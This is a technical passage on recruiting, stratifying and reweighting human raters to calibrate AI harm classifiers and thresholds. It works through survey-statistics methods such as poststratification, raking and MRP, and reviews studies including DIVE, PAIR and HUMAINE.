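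Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Scores rose steadily with model size and closely tracked performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so newer models should do better. Giving models more time to reason did not help.

Two of the findings are less encouraging for harm thresholds. Models were worse at simulating specific groups, especially religious and ideological ones, than whole populations. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Items near a harm threshold usually divide people, so a higher average score might not mean better predictions for those items.

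Models may also answer more like some groups than others even when nobody asks them to imitate anyone. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' and people's answers to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers were closer to those of older, white, male and more educated people. It is unknown whether harm ratings follow the same pattern, so a developer should test its judge on the items that judge will rate.

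### Three checks to run

The developer needs items that were not in the tool's training data, rated by enough people from each group in the target population.

Start with error rates by group. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 items, and panels from groups A and B have judged all of them:

| | Judged by group A | Judged by group B |
|---|---|---|
| Items the group finds harmful | 150 | 250 |
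| Harmful items the classifier misses | 20 (13%) | 90 (36%) |
| Harmless items it flags | 70 (8%) | 40 (5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 87% |

The accuracy figures are close, but the classifier misses nearly three times as large a share of what group B finds harmful. A developer who reported only accuracy would overlook this. Developers should also break down the errors by the group an item targets and, for reclaimed language, by the author's group where authors have volunteered it.

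The next step is to check calibration by group. A developer can take all the items with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and work out what share of each group's ratings were "harmful". Combining many items matters because the share for any one item is unreliable when only a few people have rated it. If the share is 75% for group A and 50% for group B, the score is well calibrated for A and too high for B. Rescaling can't correct a single score for both groups, so the developer would have to report a separate score for each group or decide whose judgement the score should represent.

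Finally, for items that target a group, evaluators should measure the tool's agreement with raters from that group and recruit a second in-group panel for comparison. Without the second panel, they can't tell whether 75% agreement is good. Under the assumption used above for HateXplain, two panels of three people from the same group would agree on about 74% of items. The best model in ModelCitizens, at 75.2% agreement, may therefore already match in-group raters about as well as a second panel of three would.

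## Choose the strata, the number of raters and who rates what

To compare groups reliably, the developer has to design the rater pool for that purpose, deciding how raters will join, how many will come from each group, and which items each rater will see.

### Volunteers or a random sample

A convenience pool consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as students, staff or the first crowd workers to accept the task. Its ratings can show that some people object to an item, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how many people in the target population would object.

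With quotas, the developer decides how many raters to take from each group and accepts volunteers until every quota is full. The pool then matches the population on the traits the quotas cover. But young women who sign up for paid surveys may have a different tolerance from other young women, and quotas can't correct for that.

For a probability sample, the developer picks people at random from a nearly complete list, such as a country's postal addresses, and invites them. The developer can then use the ratings to estimate how the whole population would rate, with a margin of error, although people can still decline the invitation.

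Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three quota samples with three probability panels, all surveyed in 2021 and each with about 5,000 American adults. Pew checked their answers against 28 facts from high-quality government sources. The quota samples were wrong by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the probability panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the errors averaged 11.2 and 3.6 points. But all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

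Many of the errors in the quota samples probably came from people who tended to say yes whatever the question. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) found that 15% of the supposed under-30s and 19% of the supposed Hispanic adults in these samples answered yes to at least ten of 16 yes/no questions, compared with only 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Pew suspects that many of these people also lied about their age or ethnicity, perhaps to qualify for more surveys.

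Such people could create a false difference in tolerance between strata. If 20% of a stratum say "harmful" every time and the other 80% flag a joke at a rate of 30%, the stratum's flag rate is 44%, compared with 30% for a stratum of honest raters with the same tolerance. Recruiting more raters from the same source would only make the 14-point gap look more certain. DIVE's raters came from Prolific, which is also a panel that people sign up for. Pew didn't name its suppliers, so its figures may not apply to Prolific.

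### Proportional, equal or in between

The developer must also choose how many raters to take from each group, whether they are volunteers or a random sample. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the target population and group B 10%, and that 30% of A and 70% of B would flag a joke. Across the population, 34% would flag it. The table shows three ways to divide 200 raters, with standard errors (the typical size of an error due to chance) in percentage points.

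| Raters from A | Raters from B | Expected unweighted flag rate | Standard error of the weighted population figure | Standard error of the gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 34% | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| 150 | 50 | 40% | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 4.1 | 6.5 |

Equal groups are best for measuring the gap, which is why they suited DIVE. But their unweighted flag rate is 16 points too high for the population, so a population estimate from them needs weights. Oversampling group B more moderately, with 50 raters instead of 20, barely reduces the precision of the population estimate and cuts the error in the estimated gap by nearly a third. A developer who needs both figures should usually oversample moderately.

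Oversampling also helps when items target a small group. If 1% of the population belongs to a religion, a proportional pool of 200 raters would include about two members, too few to estimate how members judge jokes about them.

### From 30 strata to 120

Saakyan and colleagues recommend stratifying by the four quadrants of the cultural map as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. Crossing DIVE's 30 strata with the quadrants would make 120 strata (2 × 3 × 5 × 4). With 24 raters in each, the pool would need 2,880 people.

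DIVE's raters received $22.50 for judging about 50 images, or 45 cents per image. At that rate, having one rater from each of 120 strata judge each of 1,000 images would cost $54,000, and having 30 from each would cost $1.62 million. Some strata would also be nearly impossible to fill. DIVE's ethnic categories suit Britain and the US, but few Latinx people live in Russia or other countries with secular and survival values.

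Filling every combination is worthwhile if traits interact, for example if age affects ratings in one part of the world but not in another. Saakyan and colleagues looked for interactions between demographics and cultural zone in eight datasets and found clear evidence only in D3, possibly because it has the most ratings and is the only one balanced by gender and age within each zone. A reasonable compromise would be to fill the 24 combinations of gender, age and quadrant, and set separate targets for ethnicity using each country's own categories.

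The developer can't later weight ratings by a trait that nobody recorded. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) advises choosing traits that affect both who volunteers to rate and how they rate, and finding population data on those traits in a census or a good survey.

### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every group rates the same items. In a nested design, such as that of CulturalFrames, each group rates its own. The multilevel model shows why this matters. If groups A and B both rate one image, the item effect is the same for both and cancels out:

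A's average − B's average = difference between the groups + noise

In a nested design, it doesn't cancel:

A's average − B's average = difference between the groups + difference between their images + noise

Adding raters reduces the noise but not the difference between the images.

Nested designs still make sense for items that only local people understand, such as the monitor lizard that seemed a bad omen in Karnataka. To make the groups' ratings comparable, a developer can have every group rate some shared items too. If group A's ratings are 0.3 higher than group B's on the shared images and 0.5 higher on the groups' own images, A's own images are probably about 0.2 worse than B's. This assumes that A is stricter than B by the same amount on both sets, which may be wrong if the local images involve religion and the shared ones don't.

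A design can be crossed without every rater judging every item. In DIVE, the raters in each stratum together rated an average of 936 of the 1,000 images, although each person saw only about 50. Rastogi and colleagues shuffled the images within each stratum before dividing them among its raters. Each image received about 32 ratings, roughly one per stratum and six per ethnic group. Researchers can therefore use DIVE to compare ethnic groups across hundreds of images, but six people are too few to show how an ethnic group judges any single image.

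### Five, 30 or 100 raters per item

If a share p of a group would flag an item, and K randomly chosen members rate it, the standard error of the flag rate is

√[p(1 − p) / K]

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 ratings. The table shows what the developer would learn from different numbers of raters about an item that 40% of the group would flag. The last column assumes that flag rates average 40% across items, with a standard deviation of 25 points. All standard errors are in percentage points.

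| Raters per item | Number of items | Standard error for the one item | Chance that a majority flags it | Standard error of the average over all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 22 | 32% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 100 | 9 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 2% | 4.6 |

Rating many items with few raters each gives the best estimate of how strict a group is on average, or how often a chatbot offends it, while estimates for individual items are best with many raters per item. Comparing two groups on a single item takes even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 30% and 70%, the developer needs a little over 20 raters per group. If the rates are 30% and 40%, the developer needs about 350 per group.

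Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade-off for tests that compare AI models in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as human ratings and another whose answers were partly random, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to show reliably that the first was better. One or two raters per item usually worked best for scoring the models against the majority vote, but larger panels did better for scoring them against the full spread of opinion. With D3, for example, the majority-vote test needed 2,500 ratings at two per comment, while a test of the full spread needed 1,000 at 140 per comment.

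Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, even 100 ratings per item can be better than fewer. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. These findings are compatible because the last study ranked whole systems, which depends on averages across documents.

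However, 1,000 ratings at 140 per comment cover only about seven comments. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model is equally unreliable on every comment. A real model might fail only on jokes about religion, and seven comments could easily include no such jokes. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other kinds of error. A developer setting a harm threshold should cover many items with a few raters each, then add at least 30 raters per group for the items near the cut-off.

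The table also assumes that every rating is independent, but ratings by the same person aren't. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with Kumar and colleagues' data, keeping together each batch of 20 comments that the same people had rated. On several measures, the smallest sufficient number of ratings rose from 500 to 2,500.

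Suppose a fifth of the variation in a group's ratings is between people. For estimating the group's average strictness, m ratings from one person are worth

m / [1 + 0.2(m − 1)]

independent ratings. Fifty ratings from one rater are therefore worth about 4.6. If 100 people rate 50 items each, their 5,000 ratings are worth about 460 independent ones. If 500 people rate ten each, the same number of ratings is worth nearly 1,800. The drawback is that ten ratings are far too few to check whether a particular rater is consistent.

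### The same 990 conversations, four months later

Some uncertainty remains even with 40 raters per item. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 96 people in India and the US judge 990 chatbot conversations, with 40 raters for each. Four months later, they repeated this with a second pool of 96, including 19 people from the first.

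In about a quarter of the conversations, the "safe" and "unsafe" votes were close, with 15 to 25 on each side. A panel of three or five raters could easily reach either verdict on these. If the population is evenly split, adding raters won't produce a stable verdict, so the developer needs a rule for such items.

Of the 19 people who took part twice, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. These figures are hard to interpret because each conversation came with 25 questions and Aroyo and colleagues report counts instead of rates. They used the repeat to check these 19 people. They didn't report how often the two pools' majority verdicts differed, a figure that would be more useful to a developer.

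In the second round, Indian raters' answers differed from one another about twice as much as American raters' did. If this is typical, a developer needs more raters from India than from the US to estimate each country's view equally well. But the differences were largest among 12 Indian raters from one of the two recruiting platforms, so a few unusual or careless people could be responsible.

### Send items to the people most likely to object

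A developer can use a pilot to learn which group objects most to each kind of harm, instead of giving every item a large panel. Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) simulated this with DICES-350 in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*. They used all 120 or so ratings for each of 50 conversations to find which demographic group flagged each harm type most often. For each of the other 300 conversations, they drew five raters, at least three of them from the group most sensitive to that type of harm.

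They counted a conversation as unsafe if at least 10% of the full pool had flagged it, and as caught if at least one of the five selected raters had. Five raters drawn at random caught 79.5% of the unsafe conversations, and the targeted five caught 83.0%. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that were unsafe, was nearly the same (96.5% and 96.3%). The method used 7,500 ratings, compared with 42,000 for the full dataset.

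The gain is about ten more conversations out of 277. The standard was so strict that 92% of all conversations counted as unsafe, so flagging everything would have caught them all with 92% precision. The pilot used 6,000 of the 7,500 ratings. Spread over the 300 test conversations, those 6,000 would have provided 20 more random raters for each, which would almost certainly have caught more. The method makes more sense for a developer with 100,000 items, because the same pilot would add only 0.06 ratings per item.

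Targeting also changes the pool's tolerance. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of other raters would flag a joke, and one flag is enough. A panel of five other raters would catch it 41% of the time, while a panel of three from group A and two others would catch it 59% of the time. Targeting is useful for finding possible harms, but the share of the targeted panel who object doesn't estimate the share of the population who would.

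Saakyan and colleagues used a model to pick the items instead. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to separate D3's culturally sensitive comments from those that every quadrant considered safe. Half of the test comments were sensitive, so labelling every comment "sensitive" would have given an F1 of 0.67. The model scored 0.72, an advantage that was only just significant (p = 0.044).

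Even a weak model can save money. If 100 of 1,000 items are sensitive, a model that catches 72% of those and wrongly picks 28% of the rest would pick 324 items, 72 of them sensitive. A random choice of 324 would include about 32 sensitive items. However, Saakyan and colleagues left out comments that all quadrants found unsafe, which a real collection would contain. The model also needs training on similar items that people from several quadrants have already rated, so it can't replace the first round of diverse recruitment.

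### Who is missing from a paid panel

Even when an online panel fills all its quotas, every stratum lacks people without internet access and people who can't read the language of the task. DIVE has only two genders because its researchers didn't think they could recruit enough people of other genders through Prolific to fill all the strata. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, describe both Prolific and its older rival, Amazon Mechanical Turk, as centred on the US. To reach people these panels miss, a developer can interview offline or recruit through local organisations, as PLACES did through universities.

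Attention checks, such as a question with an obvious answer, can exclude some groups at higher rates than others. Among 407 American students, *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* found that Black participants were more likely to fail at least one check, while gender and age made no significant difference. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* excluded 65 of 203 students, 50 of them for failing checks. Those excluded were more likely to be Black or Middle Eastern, and only six Black participants remained.

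*Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* reports that 33 people who repeatedly failed checks differed from 919 others on eight of ten questionnaires, including those for anxiety, ADHD and autism. Random clicking also produces odd scores on such questionnaires, so part of this difference may not be real. A developer should replace the people removed with others from the same stratum. Rastogi and colleagues' main results for DIVE exclude the raters who failed, but the published data include them, so others can see what the exclusions changed.

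### Answers from chatbots

Some paid participants now let AI answer for them. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same short privacy survey on two platforms and looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated copying and pasting. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked people not to use AI, the number suspected on Prolific fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

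Other estimates vary because they measure different things:

- **Use at any time:** Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users had used language models in some of their survey work.
- **Copying or pasting:** In a pilot described by *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to do one or both on a page with an open question, but some may have had innocent reasons.
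- **Researchers' experience:** In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers had noticed AI-written answers.
- **Surveys completed by chatbots:** Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that suspected this in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't test.

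On all of this evidence, Mechanical Turk looks like a poor source of raters. Prolific looks much better, but most of these studies looked for AI-written text, while raters judging harm mostly click on answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently. For example, they were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less keen on strict data rules. Either chatbots chose those answers or the participants clicked carelessly. In a harm-rating task, such people might make a pool look more tolerant, whereas Pew's yes-sayers would make it look stricter, so a developer can't correct for bad data by shifting the threshold in one direction. Adding an open question and recording keystrokes would help identify suspect raters.

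### Pay and distress

Low pay and upsetting material affect raters' welfare and also who stays in the pool. DIVE's participants earned $22.50 for an average of 37 minutes' work, or about $36 an hour, compared with $15 in Xu and Malkin's survey. DIVE's raters first saw only the prompt and could then view the image or skip it. Parrish and colleagues point out that collecting fewer ratings also exposes fewer people to objectionable material.

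Letting people skip items is humane but can bias the results. Suppose 20% of a group skip an image because the prompt upsets them, and all of them would have flagged it. If 45% of the others flag it, the image passes by majority vote, although 56% of the whole group would have flagged it. Developers should keep the option, record who skips what, and check whether the result would change if everyone who skipped an item had flagged it.

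## Reweight an unbalanced pool

Even a carefully planned pool can end up with the wrong mix of people, and a developer who inherits an old dataset can't choose its raters. In either case, the developer can give some raters more weight than others.

Suppose 12 raters judge a joke. Eight belong to type A, whose members flag such jokes 30% of the time, and four to type B, whose members flag them 70% of the time. The target population is 40% A and 60% B. The raw flag rate is

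(8 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7) / 12 ≈ 0.43

With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would allow the joke.

### Poststratification

Poststratification corrects the mix by giving every rater in a stratum the same weight:

weight = stratum's share of the population / stratum's share of the pool

Type A raters get 0.40 / 0.67 = 0.6 and type B raters get 0.60 / 0.33 = 1.8. The weighted flag rate is

(8 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 4 × 1.8 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.54

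and the developer would now block the joke.

The correction equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in one group's share, here 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.33) ≈ 0.11. Real gaps are usually much smaller. In DIVE, they were about 0.2 standard deviations, or about eight percentage points on a borderline item. The same weights would move that item's flag rate by only two points, so reweighting mostly changes verdicts on items very close to the cut-off.

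Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few people now count for a lot. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) uses a standard formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for the effective sample size, where w is each rater's weight:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 12² / (8 × 0.6² + 4 × 1.8²) ≈ 9.1

The 12 weighted ratings are therefore worth about as much as nine unweighted ones. The loss grows quickly as type B raters become scarcer:

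| Type A raters | Type B raters | Weight of each A | Weight of each B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.48 | 3.60 | 5.1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.44 | 7.20 | 2.7 |

With only 12 raters, the verdict still depends heavily on who is in the pool. If the developer repeatedly recruited 12 new raters in the same 8–4 mix, the weighted rate would exceed 0.5 about 56% of the time and the raw rate about 20% of the time. With 1,200 raters in that mix, the weighted rate would exceed 0.5 more than 99% of the time, and the raw rate almost never would.

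### Raking

Poststratification requires the population share of every stratum. Often the developer knows only separate totals, for example that 60% of the population is type B and half is under 40, but not how many type B people are under 40. In that case, the developer can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one total, then the next, and repeats until the weights match all the totals.

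Suppose six of the eight type A raters and two of the four type B raters are under 40. The table shows how much each group counts, out of a total of 12.

| | A, under 40 | A, 40 and over | B, under 40 | B, 40 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After matching type | 3.60 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| After matching age | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| After repeating until both match | 3.17 | 1.63 | 2.83 | 4.37 |

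Matching the weights to age shifts the totals for type (type A now counts for 4.5 instead of 4.8), so the procedure has to repeat. Each older type B rater ends up with a weight of about 2.2, and the effective sample size falls to 8.7.

Raking preserves the pool's association between type and age. Type A raters in the pool tend to be younger, and nobody has checked whether the same is true in the population. If it isn't, the estimated flag rate can be wrong when age affects only one type, but not when being older raises the flag rate by the same amount in both, because the totals for type and age are both right. Suppose older type B people flag the joke 90% of the time, younger type B people 50%, and type A people of any age 30%. Raking gives a flag rate of 0.57, but if older type B people are only 20% of the population, the true rate is 0.50.

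### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Both methods take each stratum's raters at face value, however few there are. Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, first estimates every stratum's flag rate with a multilevel model and then averages the estimates by population size. For yes/no ratings, Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, give a model that in this example becomes

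log[p / (1 − p)] = overall level + type effect + age effect

population flag rate = Σ(N × p) / ΣN

where p is a stratum's estimated flag rate and N is the number of people in it. The model assumes that the effects of the different types come from one normal distribution, as do those of the different ages. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, most strongly for strata with few raters. Statisticians call this borrowing strength.

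Si (2022), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, derives a simple approximation for a model without any attributes:

estimate for a stratum = (its own rate + δ × the pool's raw rate) / (1 + δ)

δ = variance within the stratum / (number of raters in it × variance between strata)

In the joke example, the variance within each type is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If strata typically differ from the average by 0.2, the variance between them is 0.04. Then δ is 0.66 for type A and 1.31 for type B. The estimate for type A rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the estimate for type B falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and the population's flag rate comes out at

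0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.47

The joke passes again. With ten times as many raters in the same mix, the result would be 0.52 and the developer would block the joke.

If the true rates are 0.3 and 0.7, 0.47 is wrong. But with only four type B raters, a developer can't be sure that their high rate isn't luck, and estimates that allow for luck are usually closer to the truth on average. The drawback for harm thresholds is that MRP pulls the estimate for the scarcest raters hardest towards the pool's raw rate, which comes mostly from the over-represented group, whose views they may not share. Si recommends including attributes that predict the answers, so that the model pulls a small stratum's estimate towards the rate predicted from those attributes instead of the overall average.

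Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested how much borrowing strength helps in practice, using a Korean survey of media use with 14 strata defined by sex and age. Kim drew small samples from more than 8,000 people and compared the resulting estimates with the full survey's figures. With 50 people, simply averaging each stratum's answers gave an average error of 13.0 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for MRP. With 800 people, the errors were 4.7 and 3.0 points. MRP with 100 people was about as accurate as simple averaging with 384.

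These are errors for individual strata, where borrowing information from other strata helps most, and media use is probably more strongly correlated with age than harm ratings are. MRP's 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the full survey's figure only 86% of the time with 50 people and 82% with 800.

In *Know your population and know your model*, Kennedy and Gelman (2019) recommend MRP for psychology's convenience samples but doubt that it would add much to an experiment with about 50 people. Few safety datasets have that many raters per item. In DIVE, each image has about one rating from each of 30 strata, which is too few to fit a separate model for each image. A developer can instead fit one model to all the images, with group effects that vary by type of harm. The estimate for a single image then depends partly on how the same groups rated similar images.

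### The PAIR experiment

The methods so far produce a better flag rate, but a developer also needs a classifier that reproduces it. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* tests a simple way to train one by copying the labels of under-represented raters. The method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, scales the poststratification weights, rounds them, and includes each label that many times. In the joke example, weights of 0.6 and 1.8 become 1 and 3. This gives the training data eight type A labels and 12 type B labels, the right 40–60 mix, but the copies add no new opinions.

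The experiment used 3,000 English-language tweets, with labels from 12 real raters for each. The researchers then invented a population in which half the people were less likely than the real raters to flag any given tweet and half were more likely. For example, if 50% of the real raters found a tweet offensive, the lenient type might flag it 30% of the time and the strict type 70%. The shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points in each direction, and the researchers generated new labels at random from these probabilities.

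| Training data | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected | 6 | 3, each included twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,000 of the tweets, tested it on 500, and averaged the results over five training runs. Calibration error was the average distance between the model's score for a tweet and the share of real raters who had flagged it.

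For offensive language, unbalanced data produced worse calibration, and the error grew as the two types differed more. The corrected data did about as well as the representative data. F1, which measures only whether the final yes/no answers are right, hardly differed among the four.

With nine lenient labels and three strict ones, an ideal classifier's score is too low by half the shift, or 15 points when the shift is 30. A tweet that 60% of the population would flag then scores 0.45 and falls below a cut-off of 0.5. F1 didn't reveal this problem because most tweets are too far from the cut-off for 15 points to change how they are classified. A developer who checks only F1 could therefore use a badly skewed pool without noticing, and then choose a cut-off as if each score matched the share of the population that would flag the tweet.

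The correction didn't help with hate speech, which made up only about 17% of the labels. For moderate shifts, the model trained on representative data had the worst calibration. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of their simulation. Their calibration measure may also have contributed. For example, if no real rater flagged a tweet and the shift is 20 points, the lenient type stays at 0% and the strict type rises to 20%, so 10% of the simulated population would flag it. A model that learns this correctly scores the tweet 0.10, but the test compares that score with the real raters' 0% and counts the difference as an error.

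This problem disappears for ambiguous tweets, meaning those that 40% to 60% of the real raters had flagged. On these tweets, the corrected data again matched the representative data in calibration and did better than the unbalanced data, for both offensive language and hate speech.

These results depend on simulated groups. Every member of a type had the same tolerance, the two types differed by the same amount on nearly every tweet, and the strict raters in the pool were exactly representative of strict people in the population. Even the smallest shift separated the types by ten points, which is more than the gaps in DIVE imply. The experiment therefore shows that copying labels can undo an imbalance when the developer has divided raters into exactly the right groups. It doesn't show whether grouping them by age, gender or country would work as well.

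### Reweighting real raters

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, reweighted ratings from real people, the 1,394 PRISM raters who had scored chatbot replies. They set targets for seven attributes, including religion and education, to match American adults. Then they calculated each rater's chance of being picked in a lottery for 145-person panels that met these targets, and used those chances as weights. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on all the ratings with equal weights, another on the weighted ratings, and a third on the ratings of a single panel.

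An AI judge compared the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults helped write. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The single-panel model beat the unweighted one 62% of the time.

Sana and colleagues conclude that selecting a representative panel works better than correcting the data afterwards. But they also prove that the weighted training objective is the average of the objectives for all possible panels, so both methods aim for the same mix of people. Most of the difference between 52% and 62% must therefore come from something else. They may have drawn an unusually good panel by chance, or the model may have benefited from seeing a tenth of the data about 20 times instead of all of it twice. They confirmed that the single-panel model still came first when they trained it for fewer steps, but they didn't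 try other panels.

Even the weighted model's small advantage may not come from demographics. Its training also stopped prolific raters from counting more than others, which the unweighted training apparently did not. And although the panel matched American demographics, only 56 of its 145 members were in the US.

### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the largest project of this kind, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the US and Britain talked with two anonymous chatbots at once and said which was better. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has an interest in showing that diverse panels matter.

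HUMAINE has 22 overlapping strata: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in Britain. A young Hispanic Democrat, for example, belongs to three of them. Crossing age, ethnicity and politics within each country would give 96 strata. Each of the 22 has 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, so the results need weights to reduce small groups to their real share of the population.

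The weighting differs from ordinary poststratification. A multilevel model gives each chatbot a base level of skill and adjusts it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then average each set of adjustments with census weights and add the results:

population skill = base skill + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment) / √3

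Like raking, this requires only separate totals. The model has no term for combinations, so it assumes that being young changes a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their ethnicity or politics. That may be acceptable for ranking chatbots, but in DICES some of the largest differences in harm ratings appeared only when researchers combined race and gender. (HUMAINE doesn't adjust for gender at all.)

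Chatbot rankings varied most with age. A chatbot's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among young Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. This is weak evidence about harm ratings, since age made practically no difference to how harmful DIVE's raters found images.

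When participants compared the chatbots on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties, against 10% when they picked an overall winner. Participants had chosen their own topics, such as health, sport and cooking, which rarely tested a chatbot's limits. To learn about harm, a developer needs items that raise it. Even a clear preference would not reveal a threshold, because a person can find one reply safer than another and still consider both acceptable or both unacceptable.

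HUMAINE's method of oversampling small groups, modelling all groups together and weighting the results transfers to harm ratings. For a harm threshold, the model should include the combinations of attributes that matter, and the developer should convert each group's estimate into a flag rate before averaging. Averaging on the model's own scale, as HUMAINE does, can change which side has the majority. If 40% of people would flag an item with probability 0.99 and the rest with probability 0.15, the true flag rate is 0.49, but averaging the log odds and converting back gives 0.69.

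### Empty strata and huge weights

Gao and colleagues note that when a stratum has no raters, survey researchers usually merge it with another stratum or weight only to the totals for each characteristic separately. Researchers who merge strata assume that the missing people resemble those in the stratum they join.

MRP can estimate ratings for an empty stratum from the other strata. Suppose all four type B raters are under 40 and flag the joke 70% of the time, while younger type A raters flag it 20% of the time and older ones 40%. Being older multiplies the odds of flagging by about 2.7 among type A raters. If the same is true of type B, older type B people would flag the joke 86% of the time, before any pull towards the average. The ratings can't confirm that assumption, because the pool has no older type B raters.

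Such guesses were fairly good in Kim's survey. When Kim removed one stratum at a time, MRP's average error for the missing stratum was 11.1 points with 50 people and 4.6 with 800. A model that ignored age and sex, and could only pull estimates towards a general average, was off by 12.6 points with 800. Kim also tried replacing the missing people's answers with AI-written answers from simulated Koreans, which were off by about 14 points. Using one AI model's answers as a predictor within MRP reduced the error with 50 people from 11.1 to 8.3 points, though Kim added this test after seeing the main results.

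A different problem arises when a large stratum has only one rater. With 11 type A raters and one type B rater, the B rater has a weight of 7.2, which is 60% of the total. The weighted rate is at least 0.60 if that person flags the joke and at most 0.40 if they don't, so they alone decide the verdict.

Capping the weights limits this influence but brings back some of the original imbalance. With a cap of 3, the effective sample size doubles to about 5.5. The type B rater then accounts for 38% of the total weight, and the expected flag rate drops from 0.54 to 0.45, back below the cut-off. The cap is effectively another choice about the harm threshold, so the developer should set it before seeing the verdicts and publish it with the raw and weighted rates.

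### When recruits don't resemble their group

Like quotas, weighting can't correct for recruits who differ from the rest of their group. Si shows that the remaining error in a poststratified estimate is the gap within each stratum between people who would take part and people who wouldn't, averaged over the strata.

Suppose only a tenth of type B people would ever sign up for rating work, and that tenth flags the joke 70% of the time while the rest flag it 50% of the time. Type B as a whole then flags it 52% of the time and the population 43% of the time, which is also the pool's raw rate. Weighting has therefore turned a correct figure into one that is 11 points too high. By Si's formula, weighting is sure to help if the two errors (the wrong mix of groups and the untypical recruits) bias the rate in the same direction, or if the first is more than twice as large as the second. A developer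 can seldom check this without a better sample.

People who lie about their group cause a similar problem. If one of the four type B raters is an impostor who flags everything, the raw flag rate rises by 2.5 points and the weighted rate by 4.5. Pew Research Center found signs of such people in its quota samples. Only 0.1% of American adults received three or four of the government benefits it asked about, but 15% to 18% of people in these samples who claimed to be under 30 said they had. Answers from people aged 65 and over were nearly as accurate as those from randomly recruited panels, perhaps because claiming to be old meant scrolling further down a list of birth years. Pew concludes that weighting is unlikely to work when the attributes it relies on are false. A developer could likewise ask raters about rare combinations of experiences and remove those who give implausible answers before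 calculating weights.

### Weighting by the wrong attributes

If types A and B had the same tolerance, weighting would not change the flag rate but would still cut the effective sample size from 12 to 9.

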